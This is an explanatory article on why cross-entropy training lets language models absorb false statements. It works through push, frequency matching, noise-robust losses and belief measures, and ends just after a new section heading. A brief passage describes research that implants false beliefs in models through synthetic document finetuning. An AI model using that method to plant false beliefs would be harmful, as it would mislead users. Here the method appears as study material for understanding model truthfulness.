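# How language models learn from text that contradicts what they know, and what this means for their truthfulness

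## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, mostly web pages, and the models acquire much of their apparent knowledge of the world from this training. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2". A model that learns to predict the last word has learned some arithmetic. Web text also contains errors, outdated facts, satire and propaganda, and in basic training the model learns to predict these in the same way as accurate reporting.

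A language model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.99 as the next word after "The capital of France is", and "Lyon" only 0.001. If it is then trained on a page where the next word is "Lyon", that page should change the model more than another page with "Paris" would, because the standard training rule makes larger adjustments for words to which the model gave low probability. The broader claim under test, which starts from this observation, is that a false statement contradicting what a model knows changes the model at least as much as a true statement that agrees, and that models therefore absorb falsehoods from the web as fact. Whether this is right depends heavily on what "absorb" means.

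### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, after the context "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

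Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows. The comparison yields a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(actual next word)

The probabilities of all the other words drop out of the formula. Training then moves to the next position in the text, where the model predicts from the preceding words on the page rather than from its own guesses. Nobody has to label the data, because training treats each next word on the page as the correct answer, including "Lyon" on the Lyon page.

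With natural logarithms, the loss for three different probabilities works out as follows.

| Probability the model gave to the actual next word | Loss | Perplexity of that word alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 1,000 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text. If a text consisted of just these three words, the average loss would be 3.105 and the perplexity about 22, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 22 equally likely words. The least likely word accounts for almost three quarters of the total loss. In the French example, the model's loss is 0.010 on "Paris" and 6.908 on "Lyon".

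The loss measures how well a model predicted the text, not whether the text is true. If the model gave a probability of 0.001 to both an obscure true fact and the false "Lyon", the loss is the same for both. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed the loss on a million words through five training runs of a small model with 124 million parameters. They warn that the lowest loss a model reaches on a word does not show that the model has "learned" it, because several continuations are usually possible and the best possible loss need not be zero. A rising loss on one word also does not always mean that the model has got worse, since its probabilities may now match text in general better and that one example less well.

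### From the loss to a changed model

What a model predicts depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For each weight, the training software calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

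The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. One such adjustment is called a gradient step. A step on the Lyon page alone would normally raise the probability of "Lyon" in that context and lower the probability of the alternatives.

Each training step for a large model almost always uses a batch, a set of many text sequences, and follows the gradient of the average loss across all of them. OLMo, a model with openly published training data, was trained on batches of 2,048 sequences. The Lyon page would therefore share its step with about two thousand other sequences, most of them on unrelated subjects.

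Training happens in stages. Pretraining is the long initial stage of next-word prediction on a huge corpus. Continued pretraining is more of the same training on new documents. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For chat models, this usually includes instruction tuning, which uses examples that pair requests with suitable responses and still uses the cross-entropy loss. Developers then commonly add preference training, which rewards responses that people prefer. Preference training does not rely on next-word prediction alone, so an argument based on the cross-entropy loss does not automatically apply to it.

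The training stage matters to the Lyon example because it affects how much of the data supports the false claim. In pretraining, the false page might be one among billions. In finetuning, researchers can make a falsehood the main subject of the dataset. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 machine-written documents that all supported a single false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. A model's response to this method, called synthetic document finetuning, is poor evidence of how it would respond to a single false page.

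### Learning a text and reading it in the prompt

The Lyon page can also appear in a model's prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies when asking for an answer. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes only the context and the network's temporary internal activity, not the weights. The model may still answer "Lyon" while the page is in the prompt. Without the page, it returns to its old answer because the weights that produced that answer have not changed.

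The two routes also differ in how well the model generalizes from what it learns. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used short texts that gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description. They then supplied a description and tested whether the model preferred the right name to three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored nearly perfectly. After simple finetuning on the same material, its accuracy was near zero because it always favoured names it had been trained to predict. Finetuning did somewhat better on another dataset, where the reversed facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge, but putting the data in the prompt still worked better.

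*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found a related difference between training a model on a text and putting the text in its prompt. The study used 1,320 short texts full of odd claims to measure priming, the spread of a word from a newly learned text into answers to unrelated questions. When models were trained on the texts, the probability they assigned to a key word beforehand helped predict how much priming followed. This relationship was much weaker when the same texts were in the prompt. Whether a model accepts or rejects a false document in its prompt is therefore little guide to what training on that document would do.

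### Three things that "absorb" can mean

One meaning is the size of the change that a single exposure makes. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this by inserting passages about invented entities, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, into the continuing pretraining of OLMo. They defined *effectivity* as the peak log probability of a test phrase within 50 steps after the exposure, minus its log probability just before. (The peak comes a little late because the training software carries part of each step over into the following ones.) In the French example, if the probability of "Lyon" rose from 0.001 to 0.05, the effectivity would be log 50, or about 3.9.

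"Absorb" can also refer to how long the change lasts and how far it spreads. For duration, Chang and colleagues used *retainability*, the share of the gain that survives after *t* further steps:

retainability = (log p after *t* more steps − log p before exposure) / (log p at the peak − log p before exposure)

If the probability of "Lyon" fell back from 0.05 to 0.007, about half of the gain in log probability would remain. In their experiments, the retained share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped quickly at first and more slowly later. To measure spread, they tested the exact sentence from the passage, a paraphrase, and a statement that required combining several sentences. The immediate gain was largest for the exact wording and smallest for the combined statement. Priming is a wider and usually unwanted kind of spread.

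The remaining meaning is belief, in the sense that the model later answers questions as if the statement were true. This meaning matters most to someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France.

Results on one of these do not settle the others. Chang and colleagues showed OLMo some passages ten times in identical form and others in ten paraphrased versions. The model gained more from the identical copies but forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. Surprise does not predict duration in a simple way. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), false facts that conflicted with common knowledge left traces through tens of thousands of further updates. Mundane versions of the same facts left less behind, and so did jumbled versions, which were the most surprising and would be expected to last longest if persistence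 simply rose with surprise.

A change in probability also need not change the answer. If the probability of "Lyon" rises fiftyfold to 0.05, a model that always gives its most probable answer will still answer "Paris". Chang and colleagues suggest that facts appear in a model's output only after many small gains have accumulated, which requires the model to encounter a fact again before it forgets the earlier gains. A lasting change can also be limited to one way of phrasing the fact, as the reversed celebrity questions show. And a false page in the prompt can produce a false answer without changing the weights.

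### Contradicting the model and contradicting the corpus

A text is surprising if the model gave some of its words low probability, and contradictory if its claim conflicts with what the model already predicts. The two often coincide, but the Martian government was surprising to OLMo without contradicting much that it had learned. A contradictory claim can also be unsurprising in context. For example, a model may well give "Sydney" high probability after the words "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is".

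Text can contradict what a model knows to different degrees. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims by how hard they expected each one to be to implant. The easiest were events dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Next came invented recent events that the training data did contradict, then plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air, and finally claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The Lyon page belongs with the last group.

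A conflicting corpus is a training set that contains both a claim and its contradiction. The model need not already favour either one. Suppose that 99 pages in 100 complete the sentence about France with "Paris" and one completes it with "Lyon". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has the lowest average loss, 0.056. A more confident model, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, has a higher loss of 0.070. The loss therefore favours frequency matching, in which the model gives each competing answer a probability equal to its frequency in the data. The model in the opening example might have reached its 0.99 in this way, from a corpus that already contained a few wrong pages.

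Experiments on the two situations answer different questions. Some measure how far a new text can shift a trained model. Others measure which of two competing versions a model comes to prefer when it learns from both. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) is of the second kind, and it concludes that models fail to filter out false patterns that are consistent or learnable, rather than falsehoods in general. We cannot assume that this finding also holds for a model that already knows the relevant fact, such as the capital of France.

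### What "belief" and "truthfulness" mean for a model

Most researchers in this area use "belief" to describe a model's behaviour and leave open whether the model has any inner conviction. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in preference to "knowledge", which is traditionally defined as belief that is both true and justified. The paper also requires more than a single right answer. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept paraphrases of that claim and what follows from it, such as that a viper has a brain. The models tested, which had around 100 million parameters, gave consistent answers across paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and the paper concludes that they had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

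The case for using the word has since become stronger, at least for capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different questions to models about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The authors then inferred a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, and used it to predict answers that they had held back. For yes-or-no decisions their model was

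log-odds of choosing "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each question. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, so it is less clear that talk of belief is apt for the small models used in many training experiments.

Some researchers also want evidence from inside the network. On a representational view, a model believes a claim only if some internal structure represents it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the more liberal functional view, but warns that context easily modifies a model's beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Slocum and colleagues combine the two approaches to measure belief depth. They test whether the model uses a claim in related tasks, whether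 it keeps to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. One of their models used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Belief rate, the simplest measure, is the share of test questions that a model answers as if a given claim were true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a stricter version, which counts an answer only if the model does not cite the prompt as its source. The paper's unmodified model sometimes answered as if a false fact in its prompt were true, but it almost always cited the prompt, so it scored close to zero on questions that required it to apply the fact. No version of belief rate measures how firmly a model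 holds a claim. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes this point about evidence supplied in the prompt, where two states of a model can give the same answer but respond differently to the next piece of evidence.

Truthfulness can be defined as the degree to which a model's factual assertions are true. Hase and colleagues write of making beliefs "more truthful" without defining the term. Truthfulness differs from honesty, which would require a model to assert only what it believes. A model that has come to treat Lyon as the capital of France can give that answer honestly and still be wrong. Truthfulness also differs from skill at prediction. If most pages in a corpus repeat a popular mistake, a model that predicts those pages well will tend to repeat it too.

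## 2018 to 2019: why the standard loss pushes harder on unlikely examples

An early explanation of why surprising examples have more influence came from research on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Large image collections contain wrong labels, and networks that train on them for long enough learn the mistakes too. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, traced part of the problem to cross-entropy loss. Their argument also applies to language models, because both kinds of network turn scores into probabilities in the same way and usually train with the same loss.

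### The gradient on a word's score

A language model does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, written *z*, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(*z* of that word) / sum of exp(*z*) over all words

Raising one word's score raises its probability and lowers the probability of every other word, because they all share the same sum. If *y* is the word that actually came next, the loss becomes

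loss = −log p(*y*) = −*z*(*y*) + log(sum of exp(*z*) over all words)

To find the gradient, we ask how the loss changes when *z*(*y*) rises slightly. The term −*z*(*y*) contributes −1. The logarithm contributes exp(*z*(*y*)) divided by the sum, which is p(*y*) again. So:

slope on the observed word's score = p(*y*) − 1

slope on any other word's score = p(that other word)

Training moves against the slope, so it raises the observed word's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each other word's score in proportion to that word's own probability. We can call 1 − p the push. A word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and a word with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of 0.999, about ten times as much. In the French example, where "Paris" had a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01 on a "Paris" page and 0.999 on a "Lyon" page.

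The push can never exceed 1, however. If the probability of "Lyon" were 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the loss would rise from 6.9 to 11.5, but the push would only rise from 0.999 to 0.99999. A word that is merely unfamiliar, with a probability of 0.1, already gets a push of 0.9. A page that contradicts what the model has learned therefore pushes it hardly more than a page on an unfamiliar topic. The push is much larger for "Lyon" than for "Paris" mainly because the model already predicts "Paris" so well that almost nothing is left to correct.

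### Why 1/p overstates the difference

Zhang and Sabuncu wrote the gradient in a different form:

gradient of the loss = −(1/p) × gradient of p

They concluded that cross-entropy implicitly gives more weight to examples whose labels disagree with the network's predictions, and that this helps with clean data but can make a network overfit wrong labels. Taken alone, the factor 1/p would give an example with p = 0.001 a weight of 1,000 and one with p = 0.9 a weight of 1.11, a ratio of 900.

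The equation is correct, but its other factor also depends on p. When the score of a very unlikely word rises a little, its probability barely changes. The slope of p with respect to the word's own score is p(1 − p), so multiplying the two factors gives the same push as before, 1 − p.

| Probability of the observed word | 1/p | p(1 − p) | Product, the push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
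| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

The 900-fold difference shrinks to tenfold if influence is measured at the scores. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) argued for this measure in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* because the gradient reaches the network's weights through the scores. They added up the absolute slopes on all the scores and got 2(1 − p), because the other answers' scores together fall by as much as the observed answer's score rises.

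They mainly wanted to correct a mistake about a different loss, mean absolute error. For a classifier, this loss is 1 − p, up to a constant factor, so it grows linearly as the probability falls, and its gradient has no 1/p factor. Zhang and Sabuncu inferred from this that it treats every example equally. But once the softmax is included, its push is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and nearly zero at both ends. An example with a probability of 0.001 gets about one ninetieth of the push that an example at 0.9 gets. Mean absolute error is robust to wrong labels because examples to which the network gives a very low probability have almost no effect on training.

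### Ninety true documents and ten false ones

A tenfold or hundredfold larger push could lead models to treat rare falsehoods as true, but the outcome depends on what happens when the training data contains both true and false documents.

Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "The capital of France is", and that 90 continue with "Paris" and 10 with "Lyon". Let p be the probability the model gives to "Lyon", with the rest on "Paris". Each false document raises the score of "Lyon" with a push of 1 − p. Each true document lowers the score of "Lyon" by p, the probability that the model still gives to it. The two effects balance when

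10 × (1 − p) = 90 × p

and this gives p = 0.1. At that point each false document pushes with 0.9 and each true document with only 0.1, but there are nine times as many true documents.

| Probability of "Lyon" | Total push from 10 false documents | Total push from 90 true documents | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.09 | toward "Lyon" |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | none |
| 0.5 | 5 | 45 | toward "Paris" |

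The larger push per example thus leads to frequency matching, and the model gives the false answer no more probability than its share of the documents justifies. A model that samples its answers from these probabilities would say "Lyon" about one time in ten.

The top row of the table shows that the broader claim is partly right. If a model starts out nearly certain of "Paris" and then trains on this mixture, the ten false documents at first have more effect than the ninety true ones, so the probability of "Lyon" rises. As it rises, the effect of the false documents shrinks and that of the true ones grows, until the two balance and the probability stops at 0.1.

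If every document pushed equally hard, the 90 true documents would outweigh the 10 false ones at every value of p, and the probability of "Lyon" would fall toward zero. Mean absolute error has the same effect when there are only two answers, because its push is proportional to p(1 − p), which is the same for both. Under the standard loss, the extra push from surprising documents keeps the minority answer from disappearing but doesn't make it the majority answer.

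The balance depends only on the counts, so with 90 false documents and 10 true ones the model would settle at a probability of 0.9 for the false answer. If all the new documents support the false claim, that probability would keep rising toward 1. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how closely real models follow this arithmetic, using corpora that contain both versions of a claim.

### The distance a contradicted answer has to travel

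A push changes an answer's score, but the model's output depends on whether the answer's probability becomes high enough. An answer to which the model gives almost no probability starts with a very low score, so even the maximum push takes a long time to raise it enough.

Take a model that knows only two possible answers, and let *z* now stand for the score of the false answer minus the score of the true one. Then *z* = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the false answer. At p = 0.5, the point at which the false answer catches up, *z* is 0. If the model trains only on the false answer, and *z* rises at the rate of the push, then

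d*z*/d*t* = 1 − p = 1/(1 + exp(*z*))

Here *t* measures the amount of training, and one unit is enough for a push of 1 to raise *z* by 1. Rearranging and integrating gives

*t* = (*z* at the end − *z* at the start) + (exp(*z*) at the end − exp(*z*) at the start)

A false answer that starts at p = 0.00001 has an initial *z* of −11.51 and takes 11.51 + 1.00, or about 12.5 units, to reach p = 0.5. One that starts at p = 0.1 has an initial *z* of −2.20 and takes 2.20 + 0.89, or about 3.1 units.

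| Starting probability of the false answer | Initial push | Training needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 units |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 7.9 units |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 12.5 units |

A contradictory claim needs more exposures than a mildly surprising one, even though the loss pushes harder on it. If one exposure supplied a tenth of a unit, the most contradictory claim would need about 125 exposures and the mildly surprising one about 31. In a model that keeps a separate score for each answer, the true answer's score falls as the false one's rises, so the gap closes twice as fast. Both claims then need half as many exposures, and the ratio between them stays at about four.

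One unit of training raises the probability of the mildly surprising answer from 0.1 to about 0.21, and that of the nearly impossible answer from 0.00001 to about 0.000027. The nearly impossible answer's score rises slightly more, but the change in its probability is too small for a reader of the model's output to notice.

A model has to change just as much to learn a truth that contradicts what it believes as it does to learn a falsehood that does. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) looked for multiple-choice questions on which an untuned model strongly preferred a wrong answer, and reports that these errors tend to be hard to correct by finetuning, with slow or unstable convergence. Its remedy was to continue pretraining on relevant material before finetuning, which amounts to more exposure. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 that inserted false facts into trained models measured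 more directly how quickly models learn falsehoods.

### What the derivation leaves out

The calculation covers one score in one context. A training step changes the network's weights, and each weight changes by the push multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that weight. This sensitivity varies between contexts, so two words with the same push can change the network by different amounts.

The model also uses the same weights in every context, so a step on the Lyon page may change the scores for other French cities, and thousands of pages that never mention Lyon may change its score after "The capital of France is". The 90/10 balance depends on the model seeing the same context each time. If the ten false pages all came from a satirical website with a recognisable style, the model could lower its loss further by predicting "Lyon" in that style and "Paris" everywhere else.

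Most developers of language models also replace the plain update rule with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Doubling every gradient would leave the steps almost unchanged, because the size of a step depends on how large the gradient is compared with recent ones. A setting called β2 controls how far back the running measure reaches. At a common value of 0.999, it covers roughly the last thousand steps. Many developers also use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient of a batch when it exceeds a limit. This reduces the effect of every example in the batch, including the unsurprising ones.

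The order of the documents also matters. Ten false documents leave the probability of "Lyon" higher if they come in the last steps of training than if they are scattered among the true ones, because few true documents follow to lower it. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, which counteracts this effect by making each update smaller.

Finally, a false document consists mostly of ordinary words. The Lyon page may contain several hundred words about trains, museums and restaurants, with only one that contradicts the model. Later mentions of "Lyon" are less surprising than the first, because the model predicts them from text that already includes it. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) measured surprise over whole passages about science. The average loss per token was 1.25 for passages that agreed with what the model knew and about 2.2 for plausible passages with false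 claims, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.11. This difference is clear, but much smaller than the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon".

### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

The image experiments tested the theory more rigorously than a sentence about France could, because researchers could choose exactly how many labels were wrong. Before Zhang and Sabuncu's work, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. It found that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and then memorise the rest. Zhang and Sabuncu saw the same sequence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The average probability that the network gave to the wrong labels stayed low at first and then grew quickly.

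The pushes help explain this sequence. At the start, a network gives each of ten categories a probability of about 0.1, so every example pushes with a strength of about 0.9. If 60 of 100 cat pictures are labelled correctly and the other 40 have wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine categories, 60 pushes favour "cat" and only four or five favour each alternative. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) similarly describes correctly labelled examples as dominating the overall gradient in this early phase.

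Later, when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the 60 correct examples each push with 0.05, a total of 3, while the 40 wrong ones still push with nearly 1 each, a total of almost 40. The network cannot fit these wrong labels using patterns that all cats share, but it can fit them using details of individual pictures, and it begins to memorise those details. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a network trained with cross-entropy loss ended up reproducing 75.0% of the wrong labels in its training set, and its accuracy on new pictures was 63.3%.

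This late phase is the image work's best support for the view that surprising errors have too much influence, but it depends on repetition. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, whereas language models are usually trained on most pretraining documents once or a few times. A model therefore has less opportunity to memorise a false page that appears only once.

Networks can also tolerate a lot of label noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still reached over 90% accuracy. Frequency matching helps explain this. If the 100 random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each digit receives 10, and the clean example gives the correct digit one more. An ideal model would give the correct digit a probability of only 0.109,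 against 0.099 for each of the others, but it would still choose correctly. Learning such a small difference takes more data, and Rolnick and colleagues found that the dataset had to grow with the amount of noise. They described noise as reducing the effective batch size, because the pushes from random labels largely cancel out.

Errors on the web are often not random, because people copy them from one another or make the same mistake independently. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks still had some tolerance for wrong labels that favoured easily confused categories. But *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which used labels from human annotators, found that networks memorised the annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial ones at the same noise level. The paper explains that people mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures, so their errors are associated with features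 that a network can learn. Networks' tolerance of random labels is therefore weak evidence about how they handle widespread misconceptions, where many people make the same error.

### Losses that discount surprising examples

If surprising examples are often wrong, a developer might want the loss to give them less weight. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalized cross-entropy, which lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error:

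loss = (1 − p^*q*)/*q*

This loss becomes cross-entropy as *q* approaches 0 and mean absolute error when *q* is 1. The push on the score is p^*q* × (1 − p), which is cross-entropy's push, 1 − p, multiplied by a factor that is smaller for less likely examples. Most of the paper's experiments used *q* = 0.7.

| Probability of the observed answer | Push with cross-entropy | Push with mean absolute error | Push with generalized cross-entropy, *q* = 0.7 |
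|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.308 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.180 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

They also tested a truncated version that doesn't push on examples with a probability below 0.5. They switched to it only after a period of normal training on all examples, because almost every example falls below the threshold early in training. The following accuracies, in per cent, come from experiments with a noise rate of 40%. With uniform noise, this rate applied to every category, and a wrong label could name any other category. With class-dependent noise, it applied to only five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, and wrong labels in each named one similar category, such as "automobile" for "truck", so about 20% of all labels were wrong. CIFAR-100 is a harder set with 100 categories.

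| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform noise | CIFAR-10, class-dependent noise | CIFAR-100, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0 | 45.5 | 9.0 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 |
| Truncated version | 87.6 | 82.3 | 62.6 |

Discounting helped considerably with random errors. With systematic errors, generalized cross-entropy did worse than plain cross-entropy, and the truncated version was only slightly better. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that similar categories led the networks to put high confidence on wrong labels. A loss that discounts unlikely examples will not discount an error once the network gives it a high probability.

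The poor results of mean absolute error show that a loss can discount unlikely examples too much. Even with clean labels on CIFAR-100, it reached at most 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes over the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. A network must learn from examples it gets wrong, and at the start of training it gets nearly all of them wrong. Wang and colleagues kept mean absolute error's emphasis on examples of middling probability but made the differences in weight much larger. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained with this loss reproduced only 6.5% of the wrong labels and reached 81.5% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 66.9% for mean absolute error.

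Discounting unlikely examples makes a model follow the majority of documents more closely, even when the majority is wrong and the rare answer is true. We can apply generalized cross-entropy with *q* = 0.7 to the 90 "Paris" and 10 "Lyon" documents. The pushes now balance when the odds of the two answers are 9^(1/0.3), or about 1,500 to 1, instead of 9 to 1. The probability of "Lyon" drops from 0.1 to about 0.0007. This is an improvement if the majority is right. But if 90 documents repeat a mistake and 10 correct it, the same loss reduces the probability of the correct answer to 0.0007.

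### From image labels to words

A word in a text can be unlikely because it is wrong or because the writer had many reasonable words to choose from, an ambiguity that image labels mostly lack. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three sentences whose final words have the same probability, and therefore the same loss. In the first, "house" follows "I live in a", where "hotel", "building" and many other words would also fit. In the second, an undertrained model has no useful prediction for the word after "I am confused by the". Only the third looks like an error, because a competent model gives "Annapolis" a high probability after "Capital of Maryland is", but the training text has "Baltimore".

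Their method uses the probabilities of all words to tell these cases apart. It calculates the distance between the model's predictions and a perfect prediction of the observed word:

error norm = square root of [(1 − p(observed word))² + the sum of p² over all other words]

When "Lyon" has a probability of 0.001 and "Paris" has 0.99, the error norm for "Lyon" is about 1.41, close to the largest possible value. For a word with the same probability of 0.001, but with the rest spread thinly over a thousand alternatives, the error norm is about 1.0. Training skips words whose error norm exceeds a threshold. In effect, the method removes contradictory text and keeps text that is surprising for other reasons. Early in training, all the norms are near 1, so the method keeps almost everything until the model starts making confident predictions.

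Li and colleagues support the method with the same 1/p form of the gradient and warn that a wrong word can cause a very large update. That warning is too strong, because the push on the scores is at most 1. The method can still help by preventing many pushes of nearly 1 in a wrong direction. When they trained GPT-2 Large, a language model from OpenAI, from scratch on Wikipedia articles, the method lowered perplexity on held-out text from 25.88 to 24.30. For English-to-French translation, they added untranslated sentences equal to half the original data. The BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, was 28.6 with ordinary training and 32.4 with their method. Gains on a summarisation task were small or absent, and they expect less benefit on clean, curated data.

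None of these tests measured whether the model's factual answers became more accurate. Untranslated or scrambled sentences are much easier to recognise as errors than fluent false claims. The method also cannot distinguish a false page that contradicts a well-informed model from a true page that contradicts a misinformed one. If a model had learned from an inaccurate corpus that the capital of Maryland is Baltimore, training would skip the pages that correctly give Annapolis.

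### The successors of 2023 to 2026

Later work on images has tried to keep the benefit of discounting unlikely examples without losing the ability to learn. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised *q* gradually during training, so that the network could fit shared patterns quickly at first and become more resistant to wrong labels when memorisation usually begins. The paper still describes mean absolute error as giving equal weight to all examples, four years after that claim was corrected. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) changed how scores become probabilities, because combining softmax with generalized cross-entropy makes training difficult and prone to underfitting.

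*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) compares two ways to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Mean absolute error shrinks the gradients of examples that the network gets wrong, while the unhinged loss maintains the gradients of examples that it already gets right. The paper's new losses move between these two strategies. With the unhinged loss, the "Paris" documents in the 90/10 example would keep changing the model even after it had become confident, which again favours the majority answer over frequency matching.

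Researchers have applied similar ideas to finetuning language models, where each word in a response can have its own weight. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) starts from the fact, derived above, that correction gets stronger as a word's probability falls, and notes that low-probability words can represent different kinds of cases. Among the methods it reviews, DFT weights each word by a function of the model's probability for it, and ProFit leaves out low-probability words. If the weight is simply p, the push becomes p(1 − p), which is equivalent to using mean absolute error. *PriFT* (2026) points out that such methods emphasise words to which the current model already gives high probability, and describes a variant that adds a penalty for moving away from the original pretrained model.

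*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to keep finetuning from damaging what the model already knows. It targets confident conflicts, where the model is sure of one word and the training text has another. It multiplies the loss by the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy over the most probable words and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose only "Paris" and "Lyon" are candidates, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The scaled entropy is then about 0.011, which reduces the push of the "Lyon" page from 0.999 to about 0.011. But the confident errors that *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* found so resistant are also confident conflicts, so the entropy weight would make them even harder to correct.

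### Seeking out surprising text and checking it

Choi's Autolearn instead seeks out passages with unusually high loss, on the view that these contain what the model has yet to learn, and tries to verify them before training. The model writes questions and answers about each passage, with more questions for passages with higher loss. It then checks each answer against its existing knowledge, especially whether the claimed mechanism is scientifically plausible. Verified pairs become training material, and a change in Adam's β2 is meant to give slightly stronger updates to passages that hold up under more questions.

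The test used 60 science passages and Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. Twenty passages agreed with the model's knowledge, 20 described real discoveries from after its training, and 20 contained plausible falsehoods. The model's surprise distinguished all 40 new or false passages from the 20 familiar ones. But the new truths and the falsehoods were almost equally surprising, differing by only 0.12 standard deviations.

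Verification did little to separate true passages from false ones. All 20 true discoveries and all 19 falsehoods that Choi could test passed at least one question. On average, the true passages passed 82% of their questions and the false ones 79%. All 40 flagged passages supplied training material. Changing β2 had no detectable effect either, so false passages with weak support did not receive measurably weaker updates.

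The question-and-answer format had some benefits of its own. After training, the model answered a question about one new material correctly in 54% of attempts, up from 6%, although three of the 21 questions showed significant forgetting. Average success across all 21 rose from 26.9% to 31.1%, compared with 29.3% after ordinary finetuning on the passages. Before training, the model answered 42.1% of direct questions about the falsified passages correctly. At its lowest learning rate, Autolearn left this figure unchanged, while ordinary finetuning reduced it to 36.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 19 questions, in which case the difference would be one answer.

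Choi acknowledges that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will fail to flag errors that match them. In the Maryland example, a model that had learned "Baltimore" would assign that answer a high probability, so it would accept the false page and flag the page with "Annapolis", which could have corrected its error.

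## 2021 to 2024: from repeating common falsehoods to favouring some kinds of text

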